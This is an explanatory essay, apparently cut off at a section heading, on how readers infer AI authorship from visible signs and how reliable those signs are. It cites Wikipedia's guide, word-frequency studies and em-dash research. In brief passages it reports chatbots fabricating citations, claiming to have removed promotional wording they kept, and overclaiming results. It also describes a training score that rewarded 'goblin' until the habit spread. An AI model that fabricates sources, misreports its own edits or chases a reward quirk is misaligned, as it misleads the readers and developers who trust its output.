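# Judging content by visible signs of AI generation: when the cue is reliable and when it misleads

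## What does a reader conclude from a sign of AI generation?

A sign of AI generation, often called a "tell", is a visible feature of a text, image or video that a reader takes as evidence that AI made it. In text, readers look for the word "delve", em dashes and tidy lists of three. In images and video, they look for fused limbs, distorted faces and misspelled street signs. People began to discuss these signs widely after ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. Many now use them to decide what to skip, much as they learned to delete junk email from the subject line.

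*AI;DR* (Furze, 2026) describes one response to a long public resignation letter from Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left the AI company Anthropic in February 2026. David Minnigerode, a developer, replied on the social network Threads that the letter was "definitely tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read") and also "kinda ai;dr", and winced at some of the sentences. He inferred from how a few sentences sounded that AI had a hand in them, then took that as a reason not to read the letter, and either step can be wrong.

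Other readers routinely stop reading when they notice signs of AI generation. In *Don’t Let LLMs Write For You*, a post by an editor on the forum LessWrong, Mills (2026) admits to stopping at the first "whiff of LLM smell" (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI behind chatbots). Mills stops sooner for that than for typos, broken English or a disliked ideology.

### Slop and spam

Readers who skip content because it shows signs of AI generation usually expect spam or slop. Spam is unwanted content that someone sends or posts in bulk for their own gain, whether or not AI made it. Slop is unwanted, low-quality content, usually made in bulk with AI.

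The programmer Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, argued that not all AI-generated material is slop, just as not all promotional material is spam. Willison used "slop" only for content "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". A month later, in The New York Times' *First came spam. Now, with AI, we've got slop* (2024), Willison recommended both words as a quick way to teach people what to ignore.

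People disagree about what counts as slop. The Cambridge Dictionary's 2025 entry covers any very low-quality internet content, "especially" when AI creates it, while the Oxford definition requires a language model. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) adopt the Oxford wording but acknowledge that human writing can also read as slop. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone will ever define an exact boundary. They instead list typical features: slop looks competent but has little substance, takes far less effort to produce than it otherwise would, and can be mass-produced.

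In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) analysed 516 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all containing the phrase "AI slop". They concluded that slop is "audience-contested", meaning that users argue over which AI content deserves the label and some defend good AI work against it. Their sample leaves out people who enjoy watching such content and never use the phrase. There must be many of them, since one AI-made story about a jilted ginger cat had 186.5 million views.

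Someone who calls an article AI slop is claiming both that AI made it and that it is bad. Slop is a judgment of the content, whereas spam is mainly a matter of what the sender did. The two can overlap. Li and Banks mention 75 million "spammy" AI-generated tracks that Spotify removed from its music service, which were plausibly both. But an advertisement that a person types and mails to a million strangers is spam even though no AI was involved. "Workslop", the polished but hollow office document that Kommers and colleagues discuss, is slop, but an employee who sends one such memo to one colleague is hardly spamming.

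### Two inferences and three ways to be wrong

A reader who judges a piece by a sign of AI generation first infers that AI made it, and then that it is not worth reading. Evidence for one inference does not support the other. A reader could be excellent at spotting AI text but wrong about its value, or right that most AI text is poor but bad at recognising it.

Sometimes the reader's first inference, that AI generated the text, is false because a person wrote every word. In *I've been mistaken for a chatbot* (2024), a scientist recounts how reviewers took their paper for ChatGPT's work, although it was built on a new meta-analysis and on meetings with each co-author. A writer commenting on Mills's post says they have had a keyboard shortcut for the dash since 2015.

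Other work is AI-edited, meaning that a person supplied the ideas or the draft and AI corrected, translated or polished the wording. *If you can’t be bothered to write it* (Budd, 2026) gives an example. Budd, a design consultant with mild dyslexia, used to have colleagues to check drafts but now works alone. Budd dictates a long stream of thoughts, has ChatGPT turn it into a rough draft, and then edits by hand or goes back and forth with the chatbot, sometimes dozens of times, over a few hours. A reader who notices the chatbot's phrasing is right that AI took part, but would be wrong to conclude that no person did the thinking.

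Some work that AI did make is good, or at least good enough for its purpose. One of Mills's commenters lets the chatbot Claude write technical specifications and, for the most part, research papers, because the decisions or results matter there, not the prose. Another commenter agreed only about papers that simply report an experiment and its result, and warned that Claude tends to overclaim even in those. Kommers and colleagues go further and defend slop itself. They recall that the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's paintings as kitsch in 1939; the songs are now the "Great American Songbook" and Rockwell has a museum. This history is a good reason not to dismiss a whole genre, though a weaker one to finish any particular blog post.

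Readers seldom find out when they have made one of these mistakes. A commenter on Mills's post explained that readers take AI writing without the usual signs for human writing, so it never improves their opinion of AI, and they take human writing with the signs for more bad AI writing. The commenter compared them to listeners who were sure they could tell MP3s from uncompressed music, and who assumed they were hearing the uncompressed file whenever they noticed no difference. Mills kept the advice because so much of the AI writing Mills meets is plainly bad, and guessed that attentive readers are getting better at spotting AI faster than AI is getting harder to spot. Mills allowed that skilful users of AI, whose work nobody notices, might far outnumber the clumsy ones, but doubted it.

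Some readers think it hardly matters if they mistake human writing for AI. In October 2025, in the discussion of speckx's *It's insulting to read AI-generated blog posts* on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, one commenter described hitting the back button as soon as something feels like AI. If the piece turns out to be mediocre human writing, the commenter added, nothing is lost, because they would have left that too. The Algorithmic Bridge's *It’s AI, so I Didn’t Read*, an essay from a newsletter about AI, makes much the same argument: human text that people could mistake for AI text probably doesn't deserve their time. This reasoning goes directly from the sign to the quality of the piece, regardless of who wrote it. It works for signs that are themselves faults, such as padding or empty contrasts, but not for em dashes or the word "delve", which are not faults.

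### Why the shortcut appeals

Readers have to spend time on a piece before they know whether it was worth reading. Brennan (2026), in *A Silver Lining of Slop*, describes noticing the signs partway through a text and feeling frustrated at the wasted time, annoyed at not having seen them sooner, and angry with whoever was responsible. Missing a good post by a stranger is a small loss by comparison, and the reader never feels it. Mills concedes that a half-generated text might contain "a pearl of careful thinking" but still considers it not worth checking.

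There is a more interesting reason, which is that good prose used to carry information about its writer. The economist Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when a costly act can do this. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but can see the applicant's education. In Spence's numerical example one group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group only ½. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else:

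- The less productive applicants would spend *y* to gain 1, so they don't bother if *y* is above 1.
- The more productive applicants would spend *y*/2 to gain 1, so they go ahead if *y* is below 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants correctly, even though education in the example makes nobody more productive. The sorting works because education costs one group more than the other. If a unit cost everyone ½, both groups would buy the education and the employer would learn nothing from it.

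Mills's main argument has this structure, though Mills doesn't put it in economic terms. People who write about something they don't understand produce a mess until they sort out the idea. Clear prose used to be easier for people who had thought clearly, so it was evidence of thought. Claude will write clear prose as easily for a vague idea as for a good one. If that is right, readers have lost a useful signal. The text in front of them may still be good, but its polish no longer counts in its favour, so they fall back on what they would expect from an unknown writer, which may be very little on a crowded feed.

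Readers may also value effort for its own sake. In 2004, the psychologists Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues used the term "effort heuristic" for people's use of the effort that went into a thing as a cue to its quality. According to an early summary of the study, Marginal Revolution's *Do we overvalue the difficult?* (2003), participants rated a poem or an artwork more highly when told that it had taken a long time. The effect was strongest where quality was hard to judge by other means, as it is in the opening lines of a stranger's post.

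The effort heuristic is less stable than it first looked. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. Only the first group inferred quality from effort. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, had undergraduates rate twenty everyday creative drawings and reported an "effort-derogation effect", the reverse of the heuristic. All of these experiments concerned art or poetry by people, so applying them to AI text is a guess, though a reasonable one.

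The online version of the effort argument is blunter. According to Furze, a Mastodon user proposed "ai;dr" as a joke in September 2024. The phrase caught on only in February 2026, when a pseudonymous developer's post under that title reached the front page of Hacker News two days after Minnigerode's reply. The developer saw no reason to read something nobody had bothered to write. In the passages that Feedbagel's *Balancing AI Tools* reproduces, the developer reports using AI extensively for code but regards writing as the most direct way to see how a person thinks. Furze distinguishes "ai;dr", a judgement about where a piece came from, from "tl;dr", a complaint about the time and effort of reading it.

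Budd replies that a text's value doesn't always match the effort put into it. Barack Obama did not write most of his speeches. He supplied the argument, structure and tone, the speechwriter Ben Rhodes wrote a draft, and Obama reworked it until it sounded like him. Few people would conclude that the speeches weren't worth hearing. For Budd, the value comes from the thinking and judgement behind the final piece, and a rule that everyone must write each sentence alone mostly favours people who can afford staff.

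I find this convincing against the slogan and less so against Mills.

Listeners know that presidents have speechwriters and that Obama will answer for the speech, but a reader who meets a chatbot's phrasing under an unfamiliar name cannot tell Budd's few hours of revision from a ten-second prompt. Furze, who sympathises with careful users of AI, compares them to the people in an experiment by Elizabeth Newton who tapped out well-known tunes for listeners to guess. The tappers expected listeners to identify about half of the tunes, but listeners identified 3 out of 120 because only the tappers had the melody in their heads.

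The investor Paul Graham objects instead to people signing text that AI wrote. In a May 2026 passage that Willison (2026) reposted, he wrote that he had never knowingly finished reading an email that a person signed and AI wrote, because it "feels like being lied to". His objection would stand even if the email were excellent.

### What the Hacker News moderator saw

In July 2026 the user levkk suggested in *Ask HN* that Hacker News let people mark articles as AI-generated, so that others could skip them. In reply, the site's moderator, who posts as dang, described how its readers had changed. Hacker News already banned AI-generated text in its own discussions but had no such rule for linked articles. Still, the moderator had the impression that the community mostly did not want to read AI-written articles, or at least discounted them.

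The moderator called the reaction an "allergy". Readers grow sensitive to language that sounds like a chatbot's and put writing that triggers the reaction in a "low-status bucket". They may still look at it, but it carries a stigma. The moderator saw a class distinction emerging between writing that uses AI and writing that doesn't, and expected AI systems and readers to keep adapting to each other. Hacker News would probably start asking people why they flagged an article, with suspected AI generation and spam as separate choices.

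This is one moderator's impression of one site, though the moderator does deal with the complaints. It is based partly on a list of hostile replies to AI-written articles, which the moderator compiled for authors who asked why readers had flagged their work. The list cannot show how many readers didn't notice the AI writing, or noticed and didn't mind.

Several users thought that "allergy" and "status" understated their reasons. The user grayclhn had reviewed hundreds of AI-generated documents at work and could not give useful feedback on them. When a document has a gap, the reviewer can't tell whether the author misunderstood the subject or the AI did and the author failed to proofread. Another user, Springtime, objected to undisclosed AI use because it leaves the reader to check every claim. Both complaints concern missing information about the author, and disclosure would partly address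 them. A third user replied that critics were ignoring how much a person can contribute to a generated text after the first output.

In the same thread, grayclhn wrote a long and patient reply to another user, then decided that the user's comment was "clearly ai-written" and regretted the effort. The other user denied it, and nobody in the exchange had a way to prove who was right.

### Counting the mistakes

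To find out how often such suspicions are right, someone has to collect pieces whose origin is known and compare readers' judgments with the actual origins. As an invented example, suppose a reader sees 100 pieces on a forum, 20 made by AI and 80 by people.

| | Reader judges AI-made | Reader judges human-made | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI made it | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| A person made it | 8 | 72 | 80 |
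| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of AI-made pieces among everything the reader meets in that place (20 of 100, or 20%). Recall is the share of AI-made pieces that the reader recognises (16 of 20, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of human-made pieces that the reader judges AI-made (8 of 80, or 10%). Precision is the share of pieces judged AI-made that are AI-made (16 of 24, or about 67%). The same measures apply to AI detectors, programs that estimate whether AI produced a text or image.

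The reader's false-positive rate is 10%, meaning that the reader mistakes 10% of human-made pieces for AI-made ones. But a third of the reader's accusations are wrong, because the forum has four human-made pieces for every AI-made one. That share would be higher or lower in a place with a different mix.

All four numbers concern the first inference. To test the second, someone would have to read the pieces and judge them on their merits, and a false positive would be a worthwhile piece that the reader had judged worthless. AI-edited work makes even the first inference harder to test. Budd dictated one article, ChatGPT drafted it, and Budd revised it for three hours. Before placing it in either row of the table, whoever is counting must decide how much AI wording makes a piece AI-made, and that decision can change every figure in the table.

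## Which signs point to AI generation in text, and how long do they keep working?

A sign is stronger evidence that text is AI-generated when people rarely produce it themselves. An offer to reformat the text at the end of an encyclopedia article is therefore much stronger evidence than em dashes, which many people use. The fullest public collection of signs in text is Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, a guide to spotting undisclosed chatbot text that volunteer editors compile from real articles and drafts. They call it a list of observations, not rules, and warn that many of the same habits appear in editorials, blogs and fan fiction.

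### Leftover artefacts

The strongest signs are artefacts that only a generating tool would leave behind. Many are remarks from a chatbot to its user that the user pasted in with the rest of the text. One Wikipedia user page still contained the line "Here's a template for your wiki user page", and an article about a mental health centre included a chatbot's warning that its last knowledge update was in January 2022. Others are unfilled placeholders. Someone wrote to Wikipedia to complain about its article on "Entertainer's Name", and editors have found citations with the access date "2025-XX-XX" and an instruction to paste a Spotify link where the link belonged.

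Other artefacts are pieces of code that nobody would type by hand except to write about them. ChatGPT's app shows clickable links to its sources, and when a user copies an answer, the code behind a link sometimes appears in its place. One kind, which editors first noticed in February 2025, runs the words "turn" and "search" together with numbers. Another contains the string "oaicite". Grok, xAI's chatbot, leaves its own code.

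Some apparent artefacts are weaker evidence than they look. Chatbots format their answers in Markdown, which marks bold text with asterisks and headings with hash signs, and these marks can survive pasting. But programmers and many Reddit users type Markdown every day. Wikipedia's editors give it real weight only when a page mixes it with botched attempts at Wikipedia's own notation. The phrase "I hope this helps" is a clear sign of a chatbot in the middle of an encyclopedia article, but it is ordinary politeness at the end of a forum reply.

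Invented references fall somewhere in between. In a text about Ohm's law, ChatGPT cited two papers from the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal, with volume, pages and DOI (the permanent identifier of a scholarly article). Neither paper exists, the DOIs lead to other articles, and C. L. Fortescue, the supposed author of one, had been dead for more than thirty years by its stated publication date. A reader can check a DOI in seconds. ISBNs are nearly as easy to check, because the last digit is calculated from the others and is usually wrong in a made-up number.

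People also get references wrong. Links stop working, and links to a university library fail for outsiders. Between 2018 and 2023, a quirk in Wikipedia's editing software led many people to cite unrelated medical papers by accident, so an article on rat livers ended up as a source for a list of Disney television films. Dead links are strong evidence of a chatbot only when there are several that have never worked and have left no trace in the Internet Archive.

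### What a ChatGPT link proves

A tracking tag is a label at the end of a web link that lets the site see where its visitors came from. ChatGPT often adds "utm_source=chatgpt.com" to the links it cites. Microsoft's Copilot and Grok have their own tags, while Gemini and Claude add them less often.

The tag is good evidence that ChatGPT supplied the link, but no evidence of who wrote the sentence next to it. Suppose a historian writes a paragraph, asks ChatGPT where to find the 1851 census figures, reads the page it suggests and pastes in the link. The link has the tag even though the historian wrote every word of the paragraph. Wikipedia's editors know of such cases and can check them, because each article's history shows whether the text was there before the link. A reader of an ordinary blog has no such history. The tag also stays on a link when one person forwards it to another, so the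 writer may never have opened ChatGPT.

Even a pasted chatbot reply proves only that someone pasted that passage, and the writer could have written the paragraphs above it. Still, these signs are close enough to proof that Wikipedia's rule for quickly deleting unreviewed AI pages relies only on the most objective of them.

### Style markers

Most of the signs readers talk about are style markers, meaning words, punctuation habits or sentence patterns that people also use but AI uses more often.

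One sign is that the text exaggerates the importance of small facts. A Wikipedia article described the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute in 1989 as "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics". A draft about a little-used German aircraft engine said the engine "contributes to the broader history of early aviation engineering".

A second sign is the trailing "-ing" analysis, a comment added to the end of a factual sentence. An article on the Algerian town of Douera said that it lies near Algiers, "further enhancing its significance as a dynamic hub of activity and culture". In November 2025, Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* noted that only a person can highlight something, so a sentence in which a census figure is "highlighting" something contains an unattributed opinion.

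The editors also list stock promotional words, such as "nestled", "vibrant", "boasts" and "rich cultural heritage", and report that chatbots often insert this language while claiming to have removed it. Other signs on their list are "serves as" in place of "is", vague authorities ("experts argue"), lists of three, contrasts of the form "not X but Y", and bullet points that each open with a bold label.

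The editors consider one or two AI-sounding words in a text a possible coincidence, but they consider a large number of them, in writing from after 2022, some of the best evidence of AI generation. Suppose a site publishes equal numbers of human and AI pieces, and a marker appears in 5% of the human pieces and 50% of the AI pieces. The odds that a piece with this marker is AI-made are then 10 to 1. With three such markers, the odds would be 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000 to 1, if the markers occurred independently. But a travel writer who likes "nestled" probably likes "vibrant" too, so the true odds are well below 1,000 to 1, and for travel writing they may not be much better than with one marker.

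### One sentence made generic

The editors illustrate AI style with an inventor of the first train-coupling device who becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". A longer, invented version of their example shows how many markers fit into a small space. The specific sentence might read:

> Ada Hart, a railway clerk, invented a coupling in 1871 that let yard workers join two wagons without standing between them.

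The generic version might read:

> Ada Hart stands as a revolutionary titan of industry, leaving an indelible mark on the vibrant landscape of rail transport. Her coupling was not just an invention but a testament to courage, ingenuity and perseverance — a legacy that continues to inspire.

| Words in the generic version | Style marker |
|---|---|
| "stands as" | A grander substitute for "is" |
| "revolutionary titan of industry" | Promotional praise in place of a fact |
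| "leaving an indelible mark on" | Trailing "-ing" analysis |
| "vibrant landscape", "testament" | Stock AI vocabulary |
| "not just an invention but" | "Not X but Y" |
| "courage, ingenuity and perseverance" | List of three |
| The dash | Em dash before a punchy ending |
| "a legacy that continues to inspire" | Inflated significance |

The passage leaves out Hart's job, the year and the reason anyone wanted the device. With two words changed, it would suit a maker of ploughs. A human copywriter could have written every phrase, and copywriters wrote plenty like it before 2022. The missing facts are harder to disguise than the marked words, because anyone can delete the dash and "vibrant" but restoring the facts requires knowing about the yard workers.

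### Why chatbots have a recognisable style

The editors attribute the loss of detail to the way a language model produces text. The model repeatedly predicts what is likely to come next, based on the writing it was trained on. Very little of that writing mentions a particular train coupling, and much of it praises famous people in general terms, so the model is more likely to produce general praise. The editors call this regression to the mean and compare the result to a portrait that fades to a blur while someone shouts ever louder about how important the sitter is.

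This explains the missing yard workers but not "delve", which was rare in scientific abstracts before 2023. A model that reproduced common wording would have used it about as rarely as scientists did. Something else must have made the word more frequent, most likely a later stage of training in which developers have the model write answers, score them, often using people's ratings, and adjust the model towards whatever scored well. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) describes a study in which Juzek and Ward concluded that this stage, not the original training text, was the most likely source of words such as "delve" and "explore". Some of the words they examined were three to five times as frequent in model output as in human text.

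OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case in the company's own product. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, mostly in whimsical metaphors. Staff traced the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The system used to score answers when training this personality gave higher scores to those with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets staff audited.

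Mentions of goblins also increased in answers outside the Nerdy personality, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which a playful answer that mentions a goblin scores well, the model produces more of them, and some of its answers become training examples for the next round. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and also mentioned goblins often. Nobody had chosen the word, and if "delve" and the em dash arose in a similar way, there is no reason to expect such habits to make sense or to last.

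According to McGill, some journalists instead think that "delve" came from workers in Africa who helped to moderate chatbots' output, since the word is more common in African English. The two explanations could both be true, because the scoring might partly reward the raters' own English.

### Signs that Wikipedia's editors reject

The field guide lists popular indicators that its editors consider ineffective. Perfect grammar is one, because many people write well. Formal or academic prose is another, because chatbots' overuse of certain formal words doesn't make all formal writing suspicious. Transition words such as "consequently" are also on the list, because they are common in human essays and only a few are especially common in AI text. The editors also reject "bland" or "robotic" prose as a sign, since chatbot text tends to be wordy and upbeat and may not seem robotic to an inexperienced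 reader.

Missing sources aren't a reliable sign either. More than 570,000 Wikipedia articles carry a request for citations, most of them older than chatbots, and current chatbots do cite sources, accurately or not. A mixture of casual and formal language may only mean that the writer is young, works in a technical field or is neurodivergent.

The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) gives nearly the opposite advice, which is to look for bland, pretentious prose full of Latinate words. Its journalists had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write versions of the newspaper's articles from summaries, and compared the results over 1.2 million words. The chatbots used more rare words, scientific terms and nouns made from verbs, such as "expansion", than the journalists.

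Both can be right, because they compare AI text with different human writing. The Economist compared chatbots with journalists and, as a further check, with successful novelists. Some of the contributors Wikipedia's editors deal with are academics or civil servants and write like them. "Interdependence" is slightly suspicious in a sports report but unremarkable in a paper on trade. The Economist's comparison also found oddities that few readers look for, such as fewer commas, hardly any parentheses and a heavy overuse of "and".

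The editors accept some evidence that a person wrote a text. Anything published before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is almost certainly human, even if it seems to show every sign on the list, and the editors have found such passages. They also suggest asking the contributor. Someone who can explain how a wrong link got into an article, and supply the right one, probably made an ordinary mistake.

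### Counting words across millions of papers

The change in vocabulary is easy to see across millions of abstracts, though a single abstract can't show how often AI writes them. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they extended the pre-ChatGPT trend and measured how far actual use exceeded it. They concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, and on up to 40% in some groups of papers.

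Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?* reproduces single-word figures from an early version of the study. "Delves" appeared in 25 times as many 2024 abstracts as expected from the earlier trend, and "showcasing" and "underscores" in about nine times as many. The share of abstracts containing "potential", which was always common, was 4.1 percentage points higher than expected.

These ratios suggest that some words were reliable signs of AI use. If the old trend predicted one abstract with "delves" and 25 appeared, then 24 of the 25 were surplus. Assuming that AI caused the whole surplus, a reader who saw the word in a 2024 biomedical abstract and inferred AI help would have been right about 96% of the time. Inferring AI help from "potential" would have been little better than guessing. However, most AI-assisted abstracts didn't contain "delves".

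In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2026), Kousha and Thelwall found similar jumps across six scholarly databases: 1,500% for "delve", 1,000% for "underscore" and 700% for "intricate".

The newest follow-up is much larger in its claims. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed the full text of 1,194,287 biomedical papers and estimated that 89% of those from December 2025 showed signs of AI writing or editing. Their method corrects a flaw in the earlier one. Let *q* be the share of papers that contain a certain word, *p* the share that would contain it if nobody used AI, and *β* the share that AI helped to write. The old method took the gap *q* − *p* as its minimum for *β*. But some AI-assisted papers would have contained the word anyway, and they add nothing to the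 gap. Even if every AI-assisted paper contained the word, the relation would be

*q* = (1 − *β*)*p* + *β*, which gives *β* = (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", against an expected 33%. Dividing the 17-point gap by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word gives a corrected figure of 25%. This is still a minimum, since many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain "these". The study therefore counted papers that contained any word from a long list, chosen from 379 known markers, so that almost every AI-assisted paper would qualify and the minimum would be close to the real share. In simulations where the real share was known, the method's estimate was within two percentage points of it.

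| Texts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts, Kobak and colleagues | at least 13.5% | |
| Biomedical abstracts, Holzwarth and colleagues | 31% | 53% |
| Full biomedical papers, Holzwarth and colleagues | 52% | 77% |
| Korean abstracts in many fields, Lee | at least 7.8% | at least 20.6% |

The 89% counts any full paper with AI vocabulary anywhere in it, including papers in which a person wrote everything except one AI-polished paragraph. For random 255-word passages, Holzwarth and colleagues put the December 2025 figure at 68% in Discussion sections and 32% in Methods. For 2025 as a whole, they estimated 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for papers from other countries, which is consistent with much of the use being help with English.

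The weak point is *p*, because nobody can observe how scientists would write in 2025 without AI. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that extending the 2018–2022 trend becomes riskier every year. They point out that their results roughly match surveys, including one from mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents used language models for help with writing. Topaz and Bahl object that a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of AI use. The choice of method also makes a large difference. For 2026 abstracts in Lee's Korean data, Lee's single-word method gives a minimum of 16.1%, a set of words gives 33.0%, and the estimator from Holzwarth and colleagues gives 72.1%.

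The words that are most useful for estimating AI use across many abstracts don't help a reader judge a single one. According to *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026), AI influenced 15.3% of civil and environmental engineering abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. The common words that best separated 2025 from 2022 were "enhance", "offer", "demonstrate", "address" and "insight". Engineers also use these words often without AI, so finding one in an abstract is little evidence that AI wrote it.

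### The em dash

The em dash is the best-known style marker, and for a while the evidence for it was good. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, measured the share of Discussion sections with at least one em dash across 69,632 health-science preprints (papers posted before peer review), using an analysis plan fixed in advance. The share was 4.23% before ChatGPT, stayed near 4% through 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. There was essentially no rise in acknowledgements and data statements, which few authors would bother to polish with AI, or in a test that split the years before ChatGPT at an arbitrary date.

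Czuma suggests some reasons why AI might use the mark often. Developers train models on a lot of professionally edited prose, scoring may reward ideas that stand out clearly, and a model can produce the character without needing a key for it, which most keyboards lack.

Czuma also insists that the dash is an indicator for whole populations of papers and cannot show who wrote any one of them. Still, if authors who avoided AI kept to the old rate, they wrote at most 4.23 of every 20.3 Discussions with a dash in 2025, so suspecting AI because of a dash would have been right at least roughly four times in five. But that holds only for preprints in health science, where people hardly used the dash before. And roughly 80% of the Discussions had no dash, although AI must have helped with many of them.

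Brewster (2026) studied 1,276 essays from 143 publications on the newsletter platform Substack. Essays published before ChatGPT averaged about one em dash per 1,000 words, so a single dash in a long essay was not a sign of AI. By early 2026 the average was nearly five, which makes the number of dashes more telling than the presence of one. Miranda (2026), who learned to use dashes from William Zinsser's handbook *On Writing Well*, argues in the short post *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint* that a dash suggests AI only if the writer didn't use dashes before, which readers can't judge when they don't know the writer's earlier work.

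By the second half of 2026, em dashes no longer pointed to AI for some chatbots, and for others they pointed to a human writer. OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it had tuned GPT-5.1 to suppress them. In July 2026 The Economist found that only Claude still used more em dashes than human writers, and that ChatGPT used the fewest in the comparison. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study from the marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics. It found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used them about as often as people. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, used them 99% less often, Franzen (2026) reported that September in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*.

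Readers were still relying on older signs in May 2026. *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) recounts that social media users accused Nike that month of using AI in a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner. The post contained two signs they could point to, a "not just" contrast and a dash in the middle of it.

### Why signs stop working

The signs of AI-generated text change as models change. Wikipedia's editors now sort AI vocabulary by period. For 2023 to mid-2024, the time of GPT-4, they list "delve", "tapestry", "testament" and many others. From mid-2025, with GPT-5, only a handful remain, such as "showcasing" and "highlighting". In November 2025, their guide still listed "it's important to note" and closing summaries that begin "In conclusion" as current signs. In a 2026 version, the editors had moved both to a list of historical indicators, which also includes refusals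 that begin "as an AI language model" and answers that break off mid-sentence.

New habits replace the old ones. Druck found nearly 13,000 signs besides the em dash, and 65% of them appeared in only one company's models. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka similarly describes comparing texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini and finding that they differed much as two human authors do. Models from the same company differ too. Only 45% of the signs Druck found in GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were common to both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, which used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

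Astra used well-known signs of AI writing, such as "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than human writers did, so a reader who looks for them would suspect the human articles more than Astra's. But it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people. Claude Opus 5 wrote "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as people did.

Whether AI prose is becoming more human overall is less clear. The Economist concluded that it becomes more human with every update. Druck found that Claude's word choice had moved closer to human writing since Opus 4, but that Astra's was further from it than the older GPT-4.1's. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 reduced the distance by another 19%, though it still used 2,548 words, phrases and patterns at least twice as often as human articles did. Graphite's measurements cover far more text than The Economist's,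 and the agency published its data, so its mixed verdict seems safer. However, the agency gave every model the same plain prompt and never asked any of them to sound human.

Writers also react to the signs. Geng and Trotta, whose work Lee summarises, found that "delve" became rarer in abstracts after people began to discuss it widely, while markers that nobody talked about kept becoming more common. *Sounds Like a Machine* (Linguist in the Wild, 2026) explains this with the sociolinguist Asif Agha's term "enregisterment". Once people associate a way of writing with a type of source, they start to imitate, avoid, mock or police it. Some people who avoid the signs are hiding AI text, while others wrote the text themselves and don't want to be accused of using AI. Novaknown's *How to Tell AI Writing From Human Writing* (2026) notes that people hiding AI text can now use free tools to remove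 the signs from chatbot output.

People also pick up AI vocabulary. Yakura and colleagues, whose work Lee also describes, examined hundreds of thousands of hours of podcasts and academic talks and estimated how the use of certain words would have developed without ChatGPT. They found that "delve" and other words typical of ChatGPT rose abruptly in spontaneous English speech after its release. Speakers can't paste a chatbot's answer into a live conversation, so some of them had evidently absorbed the words, which will appear in their writing even when they don't use AI.

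People who avoid the signs of AI writing make AI use look rarer than it is, and people who imitate them make it look more common. Holzwarth and colleagues say they don't know which effect is stronger, but they expect both to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct AI editing.

The best-documented signs lasted about two years. ChatGPT overused "delve" in 2023 and early 2024, used it less later that year, and largely stopped overusing it in 2025. In the preprints Czuma studied, em dash use rose sharply in 2024, but by September 2026 the newest ChatGPT model used em dashes far less than people do. Korean abstracts showed a similar pattern about a year later than English ones. Lee found that the formal verb for "suggest" appeared in 21.4% of them in 2026, compared with an expected 5.3%, and that the favoured words changed as new models came out.

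Leftover artefacts age differently from style markers. Chatbots now seldom write "as an AI language model", so the phrase identifies few new texts, but it is as good a sign as ever in an article from 2023. To interpret a style marker, the reader has to know when the text appeared. Five em dashes on a page in a medical preprint from 2025 don't mean the same thing as five in a ChatGPT user's blog post from this autumn.

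## How well can people recognise AI-written text?

Researchers test whether readers can use these signs by mixing human and AI texts of known origin, asking people which ones AI wrote and counting the right answers. When half of the texts are AI-written, guessing gives the right answer about 50% of the time. Some groups of readers have done no better than guessing, and others have made almost no mistakes.

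### Profiles from before ChatGPT

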